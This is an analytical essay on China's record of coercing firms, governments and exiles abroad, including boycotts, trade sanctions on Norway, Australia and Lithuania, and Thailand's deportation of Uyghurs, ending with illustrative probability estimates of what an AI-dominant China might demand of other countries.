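Boycotts can do lasting damage. Registration records for new cars show that Japanese brands lost a large share of the Chinese market during a 2012 dispute over islands, and that the effect persisted. The NBA and H&M also suffered heavy losses. But Luke Patey of the Danish Institute for International Studies argues in *China's boycotts of western brands aren't very effective* that Beijing cannot punish Western investors too severely because foreign investment is crucial to its economy.

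Beijing's choice of targets supports him. Adachi and colleagues found that it rarely targets companies that bring in key technology or large investments, and prefers to target companies in consumer goods, food and tourism, where it can easily find other suppliers. In 2019 Samsung listed Hong Kong and Taiwan separately from China, much as Marriott had. A Chinese pop star stopped promoting the brand, but Samsung suffered no further consequences. The study rates the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as very low risk.

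These companies are safe because China needs what they make. An AI-dominant China would probably need them much less, and many more foreign companies would need Chinese AI. Beijing could then treat Samsung as it treated H&M, even if what it considers offensive did not change. This forecast about level 2 is based on how Beijing has chosen its targets so far.

### How other governments behave

Other governments also use access to influence speech. PEN America notes that the Pentagon lends bases and experts to films it expects to reflect well on the armed forces. The difference from China is considerable, because a studio that goes without this help can still show its film to Americans, and Hollywood regularly criticises American leaders.

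Some governments have made demands broader in subject than China's. In 2005, after a Danish newspaper published cartoons of Muhammad, ambassadors from several mostly Muslim countries urged Denmark's government to take those responsible to task under Danish law. Consumers in the Middle East then boycotted Danish goods. In 2025 American embassies asked European companies that supply the United States government to certify that they had no diversity programmes that violated American anti-discrimination law. Those letters concerned how European firms treat their staff in Europe, which has much less to do with American security than Taiwan does with Beijing's core interests.

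Democracies have also tried to remove material worldwide. In April 2024 Australia's online safety regulator ordered the social network X to take down a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid it from users in Australia, but the regulator wanted it removed everywhere. In May, a few days after the ruling on "Glory to Hong Kong", a federal judge declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to do so. The regulator was trying to suppress footage of a violent crime rather than a political song, and an independent court stopped it.

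China's pressure stands out for its frequency and its focus on peaceful political speech, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody appears to have counted American, Saudi or Indian pressure on foreign firms by the same method. The comparison still weakens the case that pressure on companies shows a wish to run other countries, because governments that plainly have no plan to run Denmark have made demands about Danish law.

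## Pressure on governments and what China asks of dependent states

Beijing treats governments that receive the Dalai Lama much as it treated H&M. The Tibetan Buddhist leader has lived in exile since 1959. Chinese officials regard him as a separatist and often warn the countries he visits that trade will suffer if their leaders meet him. He has met enough politicians for economists to test whether Beijing carries out the threat.

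### What a meeting with the Dalai Lama costs

Fuchs and Klann (2010), in *Paying a Visit*, used data on exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They started from the gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In simplified form, their equation is:

log of exports to China = β × meeting + GDP, population and exchange rate + country effect + year effect

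"Meeting" equals 1 if the country received the Dalai Lama that year or the year before, and 0 otherwise. The country effect controls for a country's fixed traits, such as its distance from China, so β measures how much exports differ from their usual level after a meeting.

Low exports to China could also make meetings more likely, since a country that sells little to China risks less when its government meets the Dalai Lama. Fuchs and Klann therefore also predicted meetings from the number of Tibet support groups in each country and the Dalai Lama's travel pattern, and used those predictions instead of the actual meetings. This works if neither factor affects trade except through the meetings, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

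Fuchs and Klann found that when a head of state or government received the Dalai Lama between 2002 and 2008, that country's exports to China fell by 8.1% or 16.9%, depending on the method. A country that sold China $10 billion of goods a year would have lost $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion in annual exports. The loss fell mainly on machinery and transport equipment, and it disappeared in the second year after the meeting. They found no such effect before 2002.

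Later work found that the punishment was even shorter. *How Do Firms Respond to Political Tensions?* (Lin, Hu and Fuchs, 2016) used monthly Chinese customs records of machinery and transport imports from 2000 to 2006. Imports fell mainly in the second quarter after a meeting and then recovered. State-owned companies accounted for most of the drop, foreign-invested firms for some of it, and private Chinese companies for none. Trading intermediaries may even have gained business. The paper notes that managers who hope for promotion or a government contract may cut purchases as a precaution, without being ordered to.

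Many leaders have declined to meet the Dalai Lama, even though the penalty is only a few months of lost machinery sales. Presidents in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico received him up to 1999, but after that only lower-ranking figures did. In 2002 China blocked its only railway link with Mongolia and banned Mongolian imports after the Mongolian prime minister met him. Beijing lifted the ban after one day, and no Mongolian official received him when he returned in 2006. The trade studies probably understate Beijing's influence, because a government that cancels a meeting in advance suffers no loss that they could detect.

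In 1989 China threatened to cut economic ties with Norway if its king or government attended the Dalai Lama's Nobel Peace Prize ceremony. The first measurable punishment came at least 13 years later, after China's economy had grown enormously. This timing matters for the lock-in premise because Beijing was beginning to enforce a demand it already had.

### Norway, Australia and Lithuania

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer serving 11 years in prison for "inciting subversion of state power". The committee is independent of Norway's government, but China punished Norway by freezing political contact and restricting imports of fish and other goods.

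*Too big to fault?*, by the economist Ivar Kolstad, estimates how much China's sanctions reduced Norway's exports to China. It uses synthetic control, a method that combines other countries into an artificial Norway with the same export record before 2010 but no sanctions. From 2011 to 2013, the real Norway sold China between $780 million and $1.3 billion less than the artificial one, and exports were back to normal by 2014. Trade still grew during the freeze, as NewsInEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott* observed, but it would have grown faster without the sanctions.

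Norway also changed its foreign policy. Kolstad found that its votes on human rights resolutions at the United Nations moved closer to China's immediately after the prize. The Diplomat's *Norway-China Relations ‘Unfrozen’* (2016) reports that the prime minister and her government refused to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014. Exports had recovered by then, but according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Full normalisation of relations with China* (2016), the two countries had no political contact from 2010 until the agreement of December 2016. Norway wanted political contact and talks on a free trade agreement to resume.

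In the 2016 joint statement on normalizing relations with China, Norway's government said that it "fully respects China's development path and social system", attaches high importance to China's core interests and "will not support actions that undermine them" (Xinhua's *Statement of China and Norway on normalization of bilateral relations*). Norwegian media reported that China had also demanded an official apology, which Norway refused (The Maritime Executive's *Norway and China Friends Again*). These promises limit what Norway may do about China but do not concern how it governs itself.

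Australia received a much longer list. In April 2020 its government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and obstructed imports of coal, timber, lobster and some beef. That November the Chinese embassy gave journalists a document listing 14 grievances. Some concerned foreign policy, such as Australia's statements on the South China Sea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Others concerned domestic affairs: the ban on Huawei equipment in the 5G network, the law against foreign interference, public funding for a think tank critical of China, condemnation of the Communist Party by members of parliament, and unfriendly press coverage.

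Beijing's demands in this document come close to level 4, because meeting every complaint would have required Australia to repeal a law and restrain its newspapers. But all 14 items concern how Australia treats China. Australia repealed none of the laws, and its exporters found other buyers for much of what China refused. China removed most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, after a new Australian government softened its tone.

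In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese" representative office in Vilnius, although most countries insist that such offices use the name "Taipei". In response, China downgraded diplomatic relations, Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs, and multinational companies came under pressure to drop Lithuanian suppliers. According to the European Commission, Lithuania's exports to China fell by about 80% in the first ten months of 2022. China had bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so the economy could absorb the loss, but Lithuania's president soon called the name a mistake.

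| Country | What angered Beijing | Cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2010 | A Nobel prize for a jailed dissident | Up to $1.3 billion in exports, and six years without political contact | Refused to meet the Dalai Lama, promised not to support action against China's core interests |
| Australia, 2020 | A call for a Covid-19 inquiry, then 14 listed grievances | Tariffs and bans on several major exports | Softer tone after 2022, but no repeal |
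| Lithuania, 2021 | The name of Taiwan's office | Most of its small exports to China | Kept the name at the height of the dispute |

The differences reflect leverage as much as courage. Norway faced Beijing largely alone, while Lithuania had the European Union, which took its case to the World Trade Organization. Australia supplied most of China's imported iron ore, and Beijing did not restrict that trade, showing the same restraint it had shown Samsung.

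### The Uyghurs in Bangkok

Thailand depends on China more than any of these three countries does, and Beijing wanted something more serious from it, the return of detained Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2025) traces the case to March 2014, when Thai police arrested about 220 Uyghur men, women and children near the Malaysian border and dozens more elsewhere. In July 2015 Thailand let about 170 of the women and children go to Turkey. A week later it handed more than 100 men to Chinese authorities, who flew them out of Bangkok. Most of the remaining men stayed in immigration detention for another decade, and Thailand repeatedly refused to let the UN refugee agency see them.

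On 10 January 2025, the men began a hunger strike because they feared deportation. They ended it on 29 January, after Thai authorities assured them that they would not be sent to China. At 2:14 a.m. on 27 February, trucks with black tape over their windows left the detention centre. A China Southern Airlines plane carrying 40 men took off at 4:48 a.m. and landed in Kashgar, in Xinjiang, about six hours later. Thai officials had told the refugee agency, when it asked about their plans, that no decision had been made.

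The Thai government then changed its explanation. The defence minister, Phumtham Wechayachai, said Thailand "had no choice", according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Defends Deportation of Uyghurs Amid Western Criticism* (2025), and officials said no country had made a firm offer to take the men. Reuters then reported offers from the United States, Canada and Australia. On 6 March the vice-minister for foreign affairs, Russ Jalichandra, conceded that some countries had offered but called the offers "unrealistic", because resettlement would not protect Thailand from China's reaction. He said Thailand "could face retaliation from China that would impact the livelihoods of many Thais", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Thailand says deportation of Uyghurs was to avoid China’s ‘retaliation’* (2025).

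Governments rarely admit such a thing, and doing so is against Thailand's own interest because it concedes that the country had an alternative. The Diplomat (2025) reported that Pisan Manawapat, a former Thai ambassador to Canada and the United States, also told Reuters, "We didn't want to upset China." But Russ did not say what form the retaliation might take or whether any Chinese official had threatened it, so Thailand may have acted on an explicit threat or on what it had seen happen to other countries. China's foreign ministry said that the men were illegal migrants and that the process followed Chinese, Thai and international law.

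Russ also said, in The Nation's *Thai govt admits other countries were willing to take Uyghurs* (2025), that the ministry might have been able to send the men quietly to a third country early on, before the case attracted so much attention. If he is right, publicity worked against the detainees, because letting them go would by then have openly defied China.

The evidence that China paid for the deportation is weaker. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note that in the following months China pledged money for Thai farming, vehicle manufacturing and data industries, and they suggest that Thailand "may have considered" its economic interests. One of the two articles they cite for the pledges has a headline equating the deportation with 500,000 tons of rice. Xi Jinping announced a purchase of that size when Thailand's king and queen visited Beijing in November 2025, according to Thai PBS World's *Thailand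 prepares to ship 500,000 tons of rice to China*. But Thailand's Ministry of Agriculture and Cooperatives says that 280,000 tons were left over from an agreement signed in December 2014. Only 220,000 tons were new, and that purchase was announced nine months after the deportation.

Thailand also seeks Chinese money whether or not it has done Beijing a favour. In July 2026 its prime minister attended the opening of a Thai investment promotion office in Chengdu, China. Fear of losing trade explains the deportation better than hope of a reward, and a minister publicly gave that fear as the motive.

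Two weeks after the flight, Washington announced visa restrictions on the Thai officials responsible, a narrower penalty than the economy-wide one Russ feared from China.

### What Beijing asks where it has most leverage

If China wanted to shape how other countries are governed, the attempt should be easiest to see in poor neighbours that depend on it.

Cambodia has handed people over to China and supported it diplomatically. In December 2009 it deported 20 Uyghur asylum seekers, days before Xi, then vice-president, arrived to sign agreements reportedly worth about $1.2 billion. In 2012, when Cambodia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the group's foreign ministers failed for the first time to issue a joint statement, because Cambodia would not accept wording about the South China Sea. One analyst in The China Project's *Deepening divisions across Southeast Asia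 give China leverage* expected Cambodia to veto, "essentially on China's behalf", any regional initiative that Beijing disliked.

Laos owes China large debts, and a Chinese state company has majority control of its high-voltage power lines. Shorenstein APARC's *Southeast Asia* warns that this could let Beijing keep Laos compliant. The favours Laos is known to have done for China resemble Thailand's. In 2023 Laos arrested Lu Siwei, a Chinese human rights lawyer on his way to join his family in the United States, and sent him back to China.

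Kazakhstan's courts and police had already acted against critics of Beijing's policy in Xinjiang. In October 2022, Kazakhstan voted with China at the UN Human Rights Council against holding a debate about the region. The motion failed by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Nepal and Uzbekistan also voted against it, as did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich enough to refuse Beijing. A vote on China's side is not proof of Chinese pressure, because some governments vote against any scrutiny of a single country for fear of being next.

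These demands are at levels 1 to 3, and most concern Beijing's core interests. Beijing also made them to governments that were already authoritarian. It had no reason to ask Laos, a one-party communist state, to become less democratic.

Mongolia and Nepal are better tests because both hold competitive elections. Mongolia is landlocked and sends more than four-fifths of its exports to China. When the Dalai Lama visited in 2016, China raised fees on Mongolian shipments and waiting times at the border grew, as Lin and colleagues note. Mongolia's foreign minister then said the government would not let the Dalai Lama visit again. China could do Mongolia great harm by closing the border, but there is no public evidence that it has asked Mongolia to give up elections, ban a party or censor its press on other subjects.

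Nepal is a partial exception. Most of Beijing's known requests there concern Tibetan refugees, and Nepali police often prevent them from publicly celebrating the Dalai Lama's birthday. In 2019 the two countries also signed an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases. But when Nepal's governing communist party began to split in 2020, the Chinese ambassador held a series of meetings with its rival leaders, and the Chinese Communist Party sent a senior official to Kathmandu, apparently to prevent the split. The Nepali party broke up anyway in 2021. Beijing was trying to influence who governed a neighbouring democracy, though not the rules by which Nepal chose its government.

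China sometimes also asks other countries to change their domestic laws. In August 2019 its foreign ministry publicly urged the Philippines to ban all online gambling, just after Cambodia announced its own ban. The industry drew money and workers from China, so Beijing's interest was in its own citizens. The Philippines, which depended on China less than Cambodia did, did not announce a full ban until 2024.

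### Supplying what rulers want

Beijing can affect how other countries are governed without making demands, by selling or giving their rulers tools of control. Anthropic's argument about China relies partly on such exports.

The best quantitative evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), which compares international trade in facial recognition technology with trade in other advanced technologies. China was unusually likely to export facial recognition technology, and autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China. The paper found no such pattern in AI that countries bought from the United States. Purchases from China rose in years when the buyer experienced domestic unrest, and they coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyer's political institutions.

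The link with unrest suggests that frightened governments seek out the technology. A government under pressure from protesters might have weakened its courts and press even without Chinese cameras, so the study cannot show how much of the decline the cameras caused. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is correct, the technicians served the local rulers, and the opponents were not critics of China.

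China also promotes its way of governing by training foreign officials and politicians. In a 2024 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Niva Yau examined Chinese commerce ministry files describing 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022. She found that courses on apparently technical subjects also presented Chinese Communist Party rule as the reason for China's success. The party also helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains members of six southern African parties, all of which have governed since independence or the end of apartheid. But those who attend can ignore what they hear, and the six parties already wanted to stay in power.

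Police agreements can matter more. A draft security pact between China and Solomon Islands, leaked in March 2022, would have let the islands' government ask for Chinese police and soldiers to help maintain social order. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Crossroads of Competition* (2025) describes an "inside-out" approach in Southeast Asia, in which China has deployed internal security forces in Myanmar, Cambodia and Thailand and helps leaders maintain "regime security" to gain leverage over those countries' external behavior. The commission advises the U.S. Congress on threats from China and tends to judge Beijing's motives harshly, but even it presents the domestic help as a means of influencing foreign policy (level 3).

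The distinction between supplying and imposing matters most for inferring what Beijing wants. A Ugandan opposition politician whose messages the police can read is no better off if his own president requested the service. A ruler with better surveillance is harder to remove, and one who relies on Chinese technicians to run it will hesitate to offend Beijing. Widespread supply could therefore leave many countries less free and more obedient to China even if Beijing never makes a demand at level 4.

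### Unwilling or unable

The record contains many demands about China and very few about how other countries should govern themselves. Beijing may want no more than this, or it may want more but have been unable to get it.

Beijing's choice of partners supports the view that it doesn't want more. It works with monarchies, military governments, communist parties and elected presidents, and usually keeps working with a country after an election changes its government. The terms of its loans also support this view. *How China Lends*, a 2021 study led by Anna Gelpern, examined 100 loan contracts with 24 governments. Every China Development Bank contract in the sample let the bank demand immediate repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China. The researchers warned that other clauses could give lenders influence over domestic policy, but these protect Chinese projects and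 companies and do not prescribe a political system.

On the other side, Beijing has made and enforced more demands as its power has grown. But dependence gives less control than it appears to. China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, yet Beijing could not stop it from building nuclear weapons. Telling Mongolia to abolish elections would alarm every other neighbour and might push Mongolia closer to the United States. Chinese leaders who wanted Mongolia to change could still decide that the attempt was not worth the risk.

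To weigh these explanations roughly, suppose that a China that wanted to remake dependent countries had a 60% chance of making at least one clear, publicly known attempt by now, and that a China without this ambition had a 10% chance of doing something that looked like one. The chance of seeing no clear case is then 40% if Beijing has the ambition and 90% if it does not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. Seeing none therefore cuts the odds that Beijing has the ambition by a little more than half. Someone who counts Nepal as a clear case would raise those odds instead.

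The 60% figure is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how much Beijing would stand to lose by trying. If Beijing has held back mainly because it fears how other states would react, the figure should be much lower and the absence of demands would be weak evidence. Laos and Mongolia are examples of how Beijing behaves towards weak neighbours while stronger countries are watching.

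## What China's leaders say they want abroad

China's leaders say they have not told Laos or Mongolia how to govern themselves because they have no wish to. A leadership with limited aims would say this, but so would one waiting until it was strong enough to interfere. Scholars have therefore searched the Party's speeches, newspapers and internal documents for evidence of which kind of leadership China has, and they disagree.

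### Four official texts

Xi (2017), in *Report at 2017 19th Party Congress*, told the Communist Party that its success gave "a new option for other countries and nations" that want to develop faster while staying independent. The Lowy Institute read this as an unprecedented endorsement of China's path as a model for the world. Later in the speech, Xi opposed imposing one's will on others or interfering in their internal affairs, and promised that China would "never seek hegemony or engage in expansion", whatever stage of development it reached. He also warned that nobody should expect China to "swallow anything that undermines our interests".

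Six weeks later, Xi told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that his Party would not export its model of development or ask others to "copy the Chinese practice", according to Xinhua's *China will not 'export' Chinese model* (2017). In the same speech he offered to share the Party's experience of governing. He also said he would like to bring 15,000 members of foreign parties to China over five years (Belt and Road Portal, *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future*). The two speeches are consistent if "option" means something other governments are free to reject. They fit the prestige reading of a Chinese victory, in which countries copy China because they admire it, better than the takeover reading.

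In April 2022, Xi proposed the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles for relations between states. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes sovereign equality and non-interference as basic principles of international law. It also offers developing countries 5,000 security training places over five years. The ministry published the paper three days before the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Beijing has never condemned the invasion, so it evidently does not support every country's sovereignty.

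The most recent of the four texts, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calls AI an international public good and lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. A further plan followed on 17 July 2026. It covers eight areas, including better access to data and computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

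*China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) argues that Beijing is using the 2025 plan to export censorship. It notes that Chinese rules require companies offering generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep politically unwelcome material out of training data. But these rules are domestic, and the paper quotes nothing from the plan that asks other governments to adopt them. Chinese AI products are better evidence for the concern. A student in Nairobi who uses the Chinese model DeepSeek may find that it will not discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive, although Kenya has no such rule. This would be control over what people abroad can read about China (level 2). The sovereignty principle, by contrast, supports any government that wants to censor its own chatbots.

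### Counting the Party's words

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), published in *International Security*, is the best-known recent attempt to infer Beijing's aims from its words. It draws on 12,000 articles, hundreds of Xi's speeches, and speeches by other senior officials. The sources include People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and Qiushi, its policy magazine. With the help of text-analysis software, Kang, Wong and Chan examined how these sources used three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". American analysts often cite the first two as signs of ambition.

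They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with expansion. They describe its aims as clear, long-standing and limited. In their account, Beijing cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and above all about Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. All of these concerns predate Xi, and nearly all go back at least to the nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty.

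Many theorists expect a state's interests to expand as it gets stronger. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, yet Kang and colleagues find that its claims either stayed the same or moved towards settlement. This is their most useful argument for the lock-in premise. If weakness had been holding back larger ambitions, some should have appeared by now.

This is a fair point against a forecast of direct rule over distant countries, but it is much less relevant to exiles and critics, whom even a purely defensive government has reason to pursue. The study mainly disputes the belief that China poses a military threat to the region, so the "limited aims" it describes are compatible with nearly everything in the record at levels 1 to 3.

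Xi said in his 2017 congress speech that "socialism with Chinese characteristics" was blazing a trail for other developing countries. This is also hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim that it is not a model for the world.

### Whether the words are sincere

Kang and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. But they say Chinese primary schools teach the same message, so Beijing at least wants its own people to believe it. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending the study, argues that repeating a story to 1.4 billion people constrains leaders, because contradicting it would hurt them politically. It also accuses many analysts of bias for treating Beijing's threats as sincere and its peaceful statements as lies.

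The accusation of bias is partly right, but threats are better evidence of intent than reassurances. A state gains from reassuring others whether or not it means it, while a threat usually loses it some goodwill. The argument that public statements constrain a government is weak when that government controls the press and the schools. In December 2022, for example, Chinese state media dropped their long defence of strict Covid controls within weeks.

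International Security printed four letters replying to Kang and colleagues in its summer 2026 issue, along with their response. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the data show only "what China says it wants", and that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe. According to the summary that accompanies Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting uses of the term "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. An article that condemns "certain countries" for bullying would not be counted.

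Ghiselli, quoted in T.wai (2026), also argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen" with its power. His main example is China's clashes with its neighbours. The trade record supports him. Beijing threatened Norway over the Dalai Lama in 1989, but apparently did not start using trade to punish countries for meeting him until after 2002.

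A reader's comment under the Pekingnology article suggests that Britain, Napoleonic France, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union seldom announced that they wanted hegemony, and usually talked of protecting trade or resisting other empires. China's official language would therefore look much the same whether or not it sought hegemony. Suppose that 95 of 100 ambitious powers would deny seeking hegemony, as would 99 of 100 unambitious ones. The denial would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way.

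### Doshi's reading

Rush Doshi, who wrote one of the four letters, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his book *The Long Game* (2021). He later helped direct China policy in the Biden White House. Kang and colleagues quote his claim that Beijing has long sought to "displace the United States as world leader".

Doshi does not count words. He collected Party documents, including leaders' selected works, memoirs and records of foreign policy meetings, and gave most weight to the most authoritative. He then checked whether China's institutions and behaviour changed when the language did. On his account, China's strategy passed through three stages:

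1. After the Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, Beijing came to see the United States as its main threat. It tried quietly to blunt American power in Asia, under Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its capabilities and bide its time.
2. After the 2008 financial crisis, it judged that America had weakened. Hu Jintao, then leader, called for China to "actively accomplish something", and Beijing began building its own regional order through loans, infrastructure and new institutions.
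3. From about 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, it extended the effort to the whole world. Party texts began to speak of "great changes unseen in a century".

Checking words against conduct is better than counting phrases. The weakness is the choice of passages, because an archive that large contains support for many theories. "Actively accomplish something" could refer to foreign aid. The timing of the changes is also consistent with a government that takes opportunities as they come, without a plan for 2049.

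In January 2013 Xi told members of the Central Committee that China should build a socialism superior to capitalism and prepare for a future in which it would hold the dominant position, though he said capitalism's end would take a very long time. Qiushi published the passage in 2019. The speech's importance depends heavily on the method used, because it would add little to a count of phrases, but a reader like Doshi could give it more weight than hundreds of routine editorials.

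Doshi expects a Chinese order to bring deference from neighbours, weaker American alliances and more room for authoritarian practices. Even this falls well short of world government. It is mostly level 3, with damage to democracy as a side effect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The China Model* (2020) likewise describes a hierarchy in which other countries go along with Beijing's wishes and acknowledge its place at the top.

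### Unchallenged rather than copied

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss takes a position between these in "A World Safe for Autocracy?" (Foreign Affairs, 2019). Kuo (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, a podcast episode about the Kang study, summarises her argument that Beijing acts abroad mainly to keep the Party in power, and that it wants a world that accommodates its own system but does not deliberately spread autocracy.

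Alexander Dukalskis, whose database of repression abroad ranked Uzbekistan first and China second, similarly argues in *Making the World Safe for Dictatorship* (2021) that authoritarian governments manage their image abroad to protect themselves at home. They promote good news and obstruct bad news, targeting either the general public or particular people. For example, they may promote good news to the public through an English-language state television channel, or to one person by giving a foreign editor a free trip. They may obstruct a critic in exile by threatening the critic's parents.

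This account fits the record better than either alternative. It predicts that China would put heavy pressure on exiles and foreign speech, make demands on governments that shelter critics, and show little interest in how Mongolia elects its parliament. It also explains why a defensive aim can lead China to act worldwide, since its critics can live anywhere.

But a defensive aim has no obvious limit. Document No. 9, an internal Party directive from 2013, listed constitutional democracy, "universal values" and Western ideas of journalism as threats to Party rule. It dealt with their influence inside China. If the leadership came to see a successful democracy next door as a threat in itself, the motive Weiss describes could lead it to make demands at level 4.

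### How the choice of texts affects the answer

| Work | Texts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 2025 | 12,000 articles, hundreds of speeches | Limited aims, focused on the regime and its borders |
| Wilson Center | 1,776 People's Daily editorials, 2004–2023 | Harsher anti-American messages since about 2018 |
| Center for American Progress, 2019 | Leaders' messages to Chinese officials | Aims include diluting liberal democratic principles |
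| Doshi, 2021 | Party documents ranked by authority | A long-term plan to displace the United States |

The Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* uses the same newspaper as Kang and colleagues. Its finding is less reassuring than theirs, partly because it examines how editorials portray America, but the two are compatible. The editorials also present the Party's system as better than America's, which helps the Party's standing at home.

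*Mapping China's Global Governance Ambitions* (Center for American Progress, 2019) relies on internal messages because leaders use them to tell officials what to do, which makes them more trustworthy than speeches to foreigners. It finds that China's leaders want to dilute liberal principles in international bodies. But doing so would mainly stop those bodies from criticising China, so even this finding does not show whether the leadership is defensive or ambitious.

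The key terms can also change meaning. Beijing first applied "core interests" mainly to Taiwan, then to Tibet and Xinjiang. A 2011 government paper added China's political system, social stability and the basic conditions for its economic development. In 2013 a foreign ministry spokeswoman applied the term to islands that Japan controls. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin reviewed 108 articles by Chinese scholars and found the concept vague, which lets outside observers pick the version that fits their existing view of China.

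Most of the growth in Beijing's list of core interests came before Xi took office, as Kang and colleagues would expect. But a list that includes economic development could justify pressure over almost any foreign law that hurts Chinese companies. The claim that Beijing cares only about its core interests is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

### Non-interference in practice

Soon after the 2017 congress, Swaine asked in *Chinese Views of Foreign Policy in the 19th Party Congress* whether China's conduct would fully match its peaceful language. China's promise of non-interference is the easiest to check. Chinese police forces opened offices in Dublin and Amsterdam without permission, and Hong Kong's police claim authority over what Hong Kong exiles do in Britain. Chinese officials complained about Australia's laws and newspapers, and a Chinese ambassador tried to hold Nepal's governing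 party together. Human Rights Watch accuses Beijing of using its growing economic power to silence critics abroad.

Beijing treats Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang as internal affairs wherever people discuss them, so it would not call most of its transnational repression interference. On that view, a British minister who criticises a Hong Kong trial is interfering, but Hong Kong is not interfering when it issues a warrant for an activist in London. Applied this way, the principle of non-interference restrains other governments far more than China, and it does not protect exiles or foreign critics.

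At level 4, China's actions match its leaders' statements much more closely, and the clearest breach is in Nepal. Keeping the promise has required little sacrifice so far, because most of China's partners already gave it what it wanted. Hong Kong was a harder test, because Beijing had made detailed treaty commitments about the city's government and later had the power to disregard them. Britain says Beijing did disregard them. Beijing, however, does not count Hong Kong as abroad.

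## What the record implies about an AI-dominant China

Chinese leaders' promises are weak evidence of what they would do with overwhelming power, so a forecast has to rest mainly on what China has done. China already pursues exiles, presses foreigners over what they say and punishes governments that defy it (levels 1 to 3 of control), so the open question is how much further it would go. There is no clear recent case of Beijing dictating how a distant country runs its politics. Any claim that an AI-dominant China would do so (level 4), or would rule such a country directly (level 5), is therefore an extrapolation from other behaviour.

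### Levels 1 to 3 with fewer obstacles

Repression abroad is slow today, as the failed search for Monica Kwong in Yorkshire showed. If powerful AI removes the need for human enforcers, as Anthropic thinks it may, coercion by proxy could grow fastest, because it mostly involves identifying people and talking to their families. A county police station in Xinjiang might manage a few dozen calls to relatives in a day. Software that spoke Uyghur could call the family of every known emigrant in an evening and keep calling people whom officers now leave alone.

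Host governments also obstruct Beijing when they refuse extraditions or prosecute people who help it. If hospitals, banks and tax offices in dozens of countries ran on Chinese AI, their governments would have more to lose by refusing Beijing than Thailand had when it handed over the Uyghur men.

China also spares targets it needs, such as Samsung, but it would have no reason to if it no longer depended on foreign suppliers.

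None of these changes requires Beijing to want anything new. If China became dominant in AI, a forecaster could defend a probability of about 90% for each of the first three levels.

### A worked estimate for level 4

One precise hypothesis for level 4 is that, within 20 years of gaining a lead nobody could resist, China would make several countries change the basic rules of their politics, such as who may stand for election or what newspapers may print. Taiwan does not count, because Beijing already claims it. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not derived from a dataset, and serve only to show which judgements matter most.

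A starting estimate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. China practises transnational repression, and the chance of that might be 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.80 if it is false, since most comparable autocracies do the same whatever their ambitions. The ratio is 1.19, which raises the odds to 0.51 and the estimate to 34%. The other rows work the same way.

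| Evidence | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practises transnational repression | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Presses foreigners over speech | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Has not demanded that dependent states copy its system | 0.4 | 0.8 | 34% |
| The same absence, if weakness explains it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 47% |

The last two rows are alternatives. One assumes that an ambitious China would probably have made such a demand by now, and the other that it would have held back until it was stronger. An unambitious China gets 0.8 rather than a number closer to 1 because its ordinary diplomacy could look like a demand, as its ambassador's meetings with party leaders in Nepal did.

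On the first assumption, the record moves the estimate only from 30% to 34%. The pressure on foreigners and the lack of demands on dependent states cancel each other out, and the pursuit of exiles adds very little. The starting figure matters far more, as other inputs show:

| Inputs | Absence is informative | Weakness explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 10% | 12% | 19% |
| Start at 30% | 34% | 47% |
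| Start at 50% | 54% | 68% |
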